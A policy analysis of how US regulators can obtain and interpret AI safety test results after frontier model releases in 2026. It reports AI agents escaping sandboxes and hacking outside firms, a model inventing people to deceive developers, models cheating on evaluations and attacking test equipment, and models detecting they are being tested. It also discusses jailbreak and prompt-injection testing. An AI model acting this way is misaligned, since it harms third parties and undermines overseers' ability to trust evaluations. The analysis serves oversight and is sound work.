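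Companies like Amazon have excellent security engineers and strong reasons to test the models they sell. Google is in a similar position, as it has invested in Anthropic and competes with it. BIS would be wrong to ignore their reports. But Amazon both reported the failure and helped review the evidence after the shutdown, which gave it a conflict of interest. An uninvolved team could have repeated the technique from Amazon's report, and the conflict would matter much less if that team got the same result.

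### The developer's own tests

A developer can test its model more thoroughly than anyone else because it has the weights, the training records and the earlier versions, and can start months before release. For example, Anthropic's own tests produced the Windows result for Mythos. BIS will almost always depend on such results, if only to decide what an outside tester should look at first.

Each company also chooses its own tests and standards. OpenAI admits in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. BIS would have had the same trouble comparing results under the reporting rule it proposed in 2024.

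OpenAI suggests that companies could combine perplexity with other evaluations in a shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower number is better. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation of a model's IQ. It could help an agency decide which models to examine more closely, but it would not have helped with Fable 5, where the dispute was about safeguards.

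It would be unwise to let a developer be the only judge of a product it is about to sell, although developers do sometimes report things that hurt them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### When the tests themselves go wrong

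To test a model's hacking ability, testers give it targets inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. If the sandbox isn't fully isolated, they have given a capable attacker a way onto the internet. This happened several times in 2026.

The break-in at Hugging Face began with an OpenAI evaluation. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using two of OpenAI's models escaped its sandbox and got into several outside systems. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

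On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. An agency that hires a tester has to worry about human mistakes like this one in setting up a test, as well as about agents escaping their sandbox, as happened in the OpenAI accident.

Other testers had trouble too. UK AISI recorded unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), so a government's money and staff evidently don't always prevent this kind of problem. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet in August, during a third party's tests.

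In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten recommendations for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents include watching for unexpected activity, checking the containment before restarting an agent, and telling the government about incidents. The recommendations are sensible but voluntary, and a small evaluator may struggle to pay for the monitoring.

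The accidents also interrupted testing. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from July 23, and OpenAI's pause in September included evaluation. Both were reasonable precautions. But if Amazon had found its jailbreak in late July instead of June, BIS might have wanted an outside test of the new classifier during Anthropic's halt. The options would have been to keep Fable 5 offline for longer, make an exception to the halt, or rely on Anthropic's own results.

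CAISI, UK AISI, METR and Irregular all depend on the same few developers for access to unpublished models, so they can all lose it at once. Having several testers on call therefore doesn't fully protect an agency against losing access. It helps more when one tester lacks money or skill, because the agency can ask another.

The table compares the testers. Amazon stands for the cloud companies in general.

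| Tester | Access to models | Money and staff | Main doubt about independence | Power to compel developers | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements; downloads of published models | $10 million to $15 million a year; small expert staff | Reported White House influence; duty to promote US industry | None | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
| NSA and other US security agencies | Voluntary framework | Not public | Own interests in policy and hacking | None under the framework | No published result |
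| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements; downloads of published models | About $80 million to $90 million a year; over three times CAISI's staff | Answers to British ministers | None | Kimi K3, with CAISI, July 2026 |
| METR and Irregular | Developer's permission | Small compared with the developers | Need to stay on good terms with developers; Irregular also has them as clients | None | METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
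| Amazon | Access as a business partner | Very large | Investor, seller and competitor | None | Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 |
| The developer | Complete | Very large | Tests its own product | Not needed | Anthropic's test of Mythos on Windows |

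## How test results reach the people who decide on a release

BIS can use a test result only if someone passes it on. In the United States, the main written process for getting test results to decision-makers is in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. The order gives most of the technical work to security agencies. It does not mention BIS or specify who should decide whether a tested model may go on sale.

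### Executive Order 14409

The table sets out the jobs in the order, using the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Job | Who does it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of NIST |
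| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA |
| Decide whether a particular model meets it | "The Federal Government" | The developer, if it asks |
| Examine a covered model before release | "The Federal Government" | Not specified |
| Choose the partners who get early access | The developer and the government together | Not specified |
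| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, the NSA, CISA, and companies that volunteer |

The Commerce Department takes part only through the director of NIST, whose agency includes CAISI. He could tell Lutnick about a worrying result, since they work in the same department, but the order doesn't require him to. It provides only for sharing the benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

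Coverage depends on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the definition. The benchmark measures capability, and the order does not call for safeguard testing. With safeguards off, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should therefore get about the same score.

A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Some accounts describe this as 30 days before public release, but the order sets no limit on the time between release to partners and release to the public. If a developer finished a covered model on March 1, for example, officials could examine it until March 31, when a hundred banks and utilities would get access. The public might get it in April or in September. An earlier draft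 of the order called for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico.

The clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software. If three companies' models find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use, the clearinghouse is supposed to confirm it, keep the companies from duplicating work, and get a patch to the hospitals quickly. It was due by July 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the Treasury had not requested money specifically for it in the 2027 budget, and that a central store of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers.

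This system doesn't suit jailbreaks well, because nobody can fix one by sending hospitals a patch. Amazon's finding did reach the Treasury, which the order gives a leading role, but only through Jassy's phone calls.

### What "voluntary" means

Section 3 of the order describes the framework for reviewing models as voluntary and states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of this clause. Based on the wording alone, that is an overstatement, because the clause only rules out section 3 as a source of new licensing power, and section 5 preserves any authority that an agency already has by law. If export-control law allowed Lutnick's letter, the order did not prevent it.

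The administration also gave up very little by including the clause. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Section 5 also denies developers any right they could enforce in court, so a company that gave the government access for 30 days and then waited another three months for a reply could not sue under the order.

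The Council on Foreign Relations expected American developers to take part in voluntary review, if only to avoid stricter rules later. By late June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all accepted it, and the administration was pressing Meta, the last holdout, to join, according to New York Times reporting relayed by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #4*. A Meta spokesperson said the company hoped to sign soon.

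A request from an official who can impose export controls within a day puts pressure on a developer even if the official doesn't mention the controls. But a developer that cooperates has no assurance of being left alone. Anthropic let government testers attack Fable 5 before its release and still got the letter.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was the first indication of how this would work for other companies. On June 26 OpenAI released it only as a preview for a small group of trusted partners. The company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post, because OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the "long-term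 default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

No public document required any of this. Officials had not finished the framework, and there is no report of an is-informed letter to OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement did not mention a worrying test result. The officials who made the request may have had one, or they may have been cautious about any strong model two weeks after Amazon's report on Fable 5.

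Accounts differ on who picked the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it sent officials a list. RANE writes that the federal government vetted the partners, which suggests officials could reject some of them. The executive order describes developers and officials choosing partners together. The government's role was clearer for Mythos 5, because Lutnick attached the list to his letter. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) puts the number of approved organizations at roughly 100 and notes that nobody has published criteria for joining them. That number is close to the length of Lutnick's Mythos list and may not describe OpenAI's partners.

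Several writers concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof that the order in effect created a compulsory preapproval system. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 as waiting for government approval. But the administration has stressed that the framework is voluntary, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

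The critics describe what happened in June more accurately, though two cases in one month are too few to show a settled system. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment when it agreed to the limit. That is very likely, but it is an inference, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to keep officials happy. Whether the delay helped is unclear. Thirteen days would give selected defenders a short head start on finding flaws in their own systems, but without a published result, outsiders can't tell whether anyone used the time to test the model further.

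### The unpublished August framework

The administration met its August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was complete, and the White House then declined to release it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

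The document isn't classified, so the White House can't cite classification as its reason for withholding it. It may want to keep room to change the terms, or to avoid a public argument about who counts as a trusted partner. Those motives would be normal for a government but have little to do with hackers.

The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies in August. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text. Their complaint would apply, for example, to a start-up with thirty employees that trains a model to find flaws in banking software. Under the executive order, the start-up can ask the government whether its model is covered. OpenAI can ask too, but it has also read the rules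 and can plan a release date and a budget around them. The start-up may not find out whether its model is covered until after it has promised the product to customers.

In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent. His question about foreign governments matters a lot for testing. If the framework barred a developer from giving UK AISI an unreleased model, American officials would lose the help of an institute that has found several vulnerabilities in American models. They might not realize what they had lost, because they would never see the report UK AISI would have written.

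The framework's text does not appear to have been released or leaked by early December. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with the industry. A committee could demand the framework, though the White House could resist.

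### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced another body that may change how test results reach decision-makers: the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, heads it. The other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. All four report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None comes from the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports and houses the civilian testers.

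According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will review how agencies hear about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures of AI systems, then recommend ways for the government to respond better, including under existing powers. Export control is one of those powers. This part of the mandate closely matches the problems in June, when officials learned of the Fable jailbreak from an investor's chief executive and had no agreed way to check it.

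The mandate Trump announced does not include testing models. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Force will not work as a research laboratory and that Clayton's background is in law, finance and national security. He could still be useful as a coordinator by making sure the NSA's results reach Lutnick. But he would have to rely on the same outside testers as BIS, and he would be one more person who has to understand their reports.

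The Force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal role, so its report is due around February 1, 2027. Meanwhile, the administration's AI task force has met companies that signed the White House accord on AI. At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to check compliance. The announced dates and commitments concern what happens inside the companies, so an auditor's warning might reach a board well before it reaches BIS, or might never reach BIS.

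In the same statement, the White House said officials had concluded that AI companies' recent discoveries related to cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be right, but a bank that depends on encryption can't tell from that sentence who assessed the discoveries, or whether "immediate" means this week or this year.

### Findings, reasons and replies

When the Defense Department reviews an ordinary license application, it recommends approval, conditions or denial. Under the executive order, the NSA instead assesses what a model can do and labels models above a threshold "covered". It makes no recommendation about release. There is some sense in separating measurement from the decision about how much risk to accept, but the order doesn't assign that decision to anyone. An official could easily take "covered" to mean "too dangerous to release", when it only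 means that the model is good enough at hacking to deserve a closer look.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order's wording is less clear, since it has the director set the threshold but leaves individual decisions to "the Federal Government". The objection is sound if the NSA does both jobs, which seems likely because few other agencies will have access to the classified benchmark. The Federation suggests that federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE, take part in the assessments.

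Nobody has to give reasons either. Lutnick's first letter contained no technical facts that Anthropic could check, and the published passages of his second don't identify the "appropriate safeguards" he had found. BIS does better in routine cases, where it gives applicants reasons and a chance to respond before refusing them, so it evidently thinks it can give some explanation despite the need for secrecy.

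De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while officials gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to explain each outcome in writing against published standards. Under this proposal, they would have issued a document on June 26 explaining why GPT-5.6 was released only as a limited preview. Instead, OpenAI told its customers that the government had asked for the limited preview.

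The executive order gives a developer no right to see or answer the assessment of its model. In June, Anthropic did most of its explaining after its customers had lost access to the product. In Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". He also quoted an essay from the same month in which Amodei accepted a government power to block models after an outside assessment but asked for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

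It is also unclear what would reopen a decision. The order's review takes place before release, but afterwards a developer may train the model further or a researcher may find a jailbreak, as happened with Fable 5 on the third day. The order has no procedure for either event. Lutnick's third letter does address reopening for Anthropic, but one of its conditions, a change in circumstances, is so broad that almost any new jailbreak could meet it.

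A developer whose model is offline needs to know which test result would bring it back. Suppose officials tell a company that its classifier must stop a certain technique in 99 of 100 attempts, as measured by CAISI. Engineers can then work toward that target and ask for a new test when they are ready. If officials ask only for "appropriate safeguards", the engineers have to guess, and they may spend a week fixing something that nobody in the government was worried about.

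### Secrecy, speed and published criteria

There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. If the benchmark's tasks became public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer mean much. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from them which kinds of attack worry the NSA. There is a serious case for speed too, as the Council on Foreign Relations warns that there may be little time to build defenses because other models may soon have the same hacking abilities. A government that spent six months consulting the public about one model would probably act too late.

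Some of the administration's critics accept much of this. De Mooy considers a security review before release reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. They object to a power that nobody can check. The Center gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly names his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under the present arrangement the public might never find out if someone did.

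De Mooy proposes publishing the rules and keeping the tests secret. She points out that export controls on encryption worked this way for decades: the key lengths were public, and the government's assessment methods were classified. AI has no single number equivalent to key length, and De Mooy treats training compute only as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities. A published category such as "can attack a defended network without help" would give developers a rough idea of what to expect, but those with borderline models would still have to ask whether the category applied.

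Most of the other rules she wants would disclose information of little use to an attacker, such as how long a review can last, who makes the final decision, how a company can appeal, and how many models the government held back last year. The White House could publish all of that and still keep every benchmark task secret.

De Mooy wants a model to be cleared for release when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific law to stop it. That would keep the government from delaying a release by not answering. It could also push a cautious official to restrict a model on the last day because the testers needed another week. In June officials used export-control law, so under her rule BIS might well receive the case on day 30, with a decision due that evening and a classified report that few people there had seen.

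Providing written reasons need not slow an emergency response much. Lutnick could have sent his letter on June 12 and a two-page technical explanation on June 15, when officials met Anthropic's staff. Providing reasons would have been even easier for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had shown officials the model before the launch and agreed to wait.

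## How an agency can read a test result it could not produce

If a report on a model's safeguards reaches an official at BIS, she can't rerun the test, but she can find out exactly what the testers examined and how hard they tried, and she can check some of the arithmetic.

Outsiders already review safety documents this way. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a center at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, and the center did not test any of the models.

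### Which version the testers had

A model's name is not enough to identify what someone tested. Developers save several snapshots of a model during training, and models with different names can share the same weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models states that the company tested the final snapshots unless it says otherwise. For each evaluation, Anthropic chose either Mythos 5, to measure underlying abilities, or Fable 5, to measure what an ordinary customer gets.

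The labels can also be wrong. On June 11, two days after the release, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the card. The same day, it rewrote the description of a safeguard against people using the model to build competing AI systems, because it had changed how the safeguard worked. An official who downloaded the card on June 9 and relied on it on June 12 would have used an outdated version.

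Alignment risk is the risk of harm from the model's own misbehavior. On June 25 Anthropic changed its summary of this risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Anthropic returned to "low" for the next version, Fable 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. An official should ask what the company means by the two terms before relying on the difference.

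OpenAI made a similar correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Nineteen days after publication, it revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. OpenAI also warns in the card that the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. The official should therefore ask the testers for the date and exact version of both the model and its classifiers, then ask the developer what has changed since.

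### Safeguards on or off

In September 2026 UK AISI published the results of a test it ran on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. It gave Astra a security task in a simulated environment and checked whether it attacked software outside the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. In some runs Astra invented people to deceive developers, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

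UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behavior, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack somebody when used by a paying customer. In its report on an incident that July, UK AISI explained that it does this to measure a model's underlying capabilities, and that the test conditions do not reflect how the public gets the model.

An official would also be wrong to ignore the result because the classifiers were off. A classifier can fail, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without one. The test shows how much depends on the classifiers, but the official needs a separate test to learn how well they work.

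OpenAI's own jailbreak tests of Astra have the same limitation. The company attacked the model without the classifiers it uses in production, and it notes that this measures only one layer of its defenses. Whether the classifiers are on matters even more for Fable 5. Anthropic found that with them on, Fable 5 does about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, the older model that answers blocked requests. It would do about as well as Mythos 5 without them, so two accurate reports on the same weights could give opposite impressions of its cyber ability.

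### Time, skill and computing

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), testers had found no universal jailbreak before Fable 5's release. An external bug bounty, which pays people for problems they find, had produced none in over 1,000 hours, and outside red-teaming organizations had found none for long tasks. But Anthropic added that UK AISI "has made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

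This qualification matters because a skilled team that makes progress in a short time might well succeed with more time, whereas 1,000 hours from people who are new to the problem could be worth much less. Anthropic's system card is also careful, and describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". But in its statement of June 12, Anthropic repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and left out UK AISI's progress. An official who read only the statement would have had a somewhat more favorable picture of the safeguards than one who read the launch post.

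Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, both plain and disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. The partner tested single messages, so the result does not cover an attacker who builds up a request over a long conversation. The result also did not rule out what Amazon found a few days later.

UK AISI's record can help an official decide how much weight to give a failure to find a jailbreak. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarizes two years of AISI's tests up to December 2025. Every system AISI tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. Since experts needed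 several hours to find a jailbreak in the newer model, an official should be suspicious if a team reports finding none after one afternoon of testing.

Capability evaluations also depend on how long the testers let the model run. In December 2026 UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

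If UK AISI had stopped each run after five hours, it would have recorded 12 failures out of 12. An official reading that result might have concluded that the model could not break into a well-defended network, when the testers had not let it finish. UK AISI has found more generally that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears. It describes the Zero Energy results as a minimum.

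Other conditions made the task easier. The network had no human defenders, and UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems earlier than UK AISI intended. The official would need to weigh these conditions against the chance that a longer test, or a human expert guiding the model, would have produced stronger results.

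### What the result is compared with

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. Astra refused more often than the earlier models did, but OpenAI acknowledges that they were bound to do badly because the attacks were aimed at them. To make the test fairer to attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

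Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model must capture a hidden piece of text. It also planted a second piece of text, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the equipment that ran the test. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In UK AISI's simulation, though, Astra completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

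Both results can be right. OpenAI measured whether a model stuck on a problem will break into the test equipment, while UK AISI measured whether it will attack outside software. OpenAI also trains its models not to cheat, and designed its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misbehavior. An official would probably think Astra safer than Sol after reading only OpenAI's card, but less safe after reading only UK AISI's test.

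An agency judging uplift should compare the model with the other tools available on the day of the decision. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before then would have greatly helped an attacker, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. A comparison from last year may therefore overstate what a model adds now.

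### The margin of error

METR often summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A horizon of ten hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

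In June 2026, METR (2026) got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
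| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | No interval given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the upper end of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. An ordinary result also has a wide range. METR estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

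How to count a cheating attempt depends partly on why the official wants to know. If she wants to know whether the model can do honest programming work, a stolen answer is a failure. If she is worried about hacking, a model that breaks into the grading system has shown some of that skill. UK AISI has also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem is not limited to METR.

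METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may be a good judgment, but an official should not treat it as a result of the time-horizon test.

She should also notice that OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. According to METR, the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR admits that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

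Small samples make test results uncertain even without cheating. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%. On UK AISI's expert-level tasks, the same model passed 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Even across the whole suite of 95 tasks, that 2.8-point gap would amount to fewer than three tasks, which doesn't justify restricting one model and allowing the other.

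### When every attempt fails

Imagine that testers make 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

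The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. This comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of attempts when none has succeeded. Even then, the true rate could be about one success in a hundred attempts, which is a lot for a service with millions of users.

The rule helps officials interpret a result of zero. In UK AISI's test of Astra, GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed them in 6.3% of runs. If UK AISI had run each model 48 times, 6.3% would be three runs, and the upper bound on GPT-5.5's rate would also be about 6%, so the two models might hardly differ. With 1,000 runs each, the difference would be real. An official should ask for the counts whenever a report gives only percentages.

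Real attackers violate the assumption of independence because they adapt. Someone who gets a refusal can work out which word caused it and change the next attempt, so her hundredth try may have a much better chance than her first. The testers' attempts may not be independent either. Suppose their 300 attempts were 10 ideas, each tried in 30 slightly different wordings, and that all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. Then they have made only 10 independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%.

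Even that figure covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced boundary point jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team that tested a model in January without this technique could have had a perfect record and still missed jailbreaks of this kind. Once an attacker finds such a method, the success rate may jump from almost zero to nearly 100%, and the attacker can share the method.

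Astra attacked neither of the two planted services in the ExploitGym test, but OpenAI similarly warns that this result, from unusually hard exercises, is limited evidence about other tasks. The company added a general warning of this kind to the card's alignment section on September 9, six days after publication.

### When a classifier blocks 99% of attempts

A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts can still fail against an attacker who tries repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With a block rate of 99.9%, that chance falls to about 10% over 100 attempts, but it is back at about 63% over 1,000.

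The calculation also assumes that nobody stops him after the first few dozen blocked attempts. A developer that watches for repeated blocks could close his account, so the 63% may overstate the risk he poses. But he could open more accounts or learn from each block. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

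A block rate may also cover only one technique, as Anthropic's figure for Fable 5's new classifier does, and the rate for another technique could be much lower. Anthropic also says that in the small fraction of cases the classifier misses, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The official should ask whether an outside tester has confirmed this.

Some reports directly give the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in several attempts. OpenAI and the security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the attempts were independent and equally difficult, Astra would have resisted about 99.4% of them and Sol about 97.9%. That difference of 1.5 percentage points per attempt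 would make an attacker with 15 tries about three times as likely to succeed against Sol.

Capability evaluations have the same ambiguity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on 10 long hacking scenarios, but succeeded at least once on 9 of them. If an attacker can fail a few times unnoticed, 9 out of 10 is the more relevant number.

### When most alarms are false

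Suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 19,998 | 20,097 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 979,902 | 979,903 |
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 20,097 flags are right, or about 1 in 200. The classifier is quite good, but harmless requests so outnumber harmful ones that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If the developer cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%, about 1 flag in 11 would be right. The calculation assumes that both rates are the same for real customers as in the test, and that someone knows how many requests are harmful, though in practice that number is often a guess.

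The harm a false flag does depends on how the developer or agency uses it. If Fable 5 wrongly flags a programmer's request, she gets an answer from a weaker model, which is a tolerable annoyance. If BIS asked for a list of flagged customers and treated them as suspected hackers, it would be wrong about 199 of every 200. An official who saw 20,000 flags in a report might also think the model was under heavy attack, although there were only 100 harmful requests.

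Anthropic wrote at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and an official cannot tell from it how many of the blocks were right. A false alarm can also be deliberate, because the company blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless in order to leave what it calls a safety margin.

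A block rate is almost useless to an official without a false-alarm rate. A developer could block 100% of attacks by refusing every request, but it would soon lose its customers.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is when a model detects signs that it is being tested. The model may then behave differently than it would in real use, and an official is unlikely to notice this from a table of results.

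Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a practical problem with current models. UK AISI named it as the main limitation of its September test of Astra, because the model may have spotted signs that its environment was a simulation. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized", so testers who read only the model's written reasoning will miss some of it. Anthropic also looked for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity.

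A model can infer a lot about its test environment from a few clues. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform to see what the agent could discover. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

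Awareness of being tested could push a result in either direction. A model might behave well because it expects to be graded, or it might attack a simulated company more freely than a real one because nobody would get hurt. In UK AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, where a real supervisor might have said no. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. An official therefore can't correct for awareness just by adding a few points to the attack rate.

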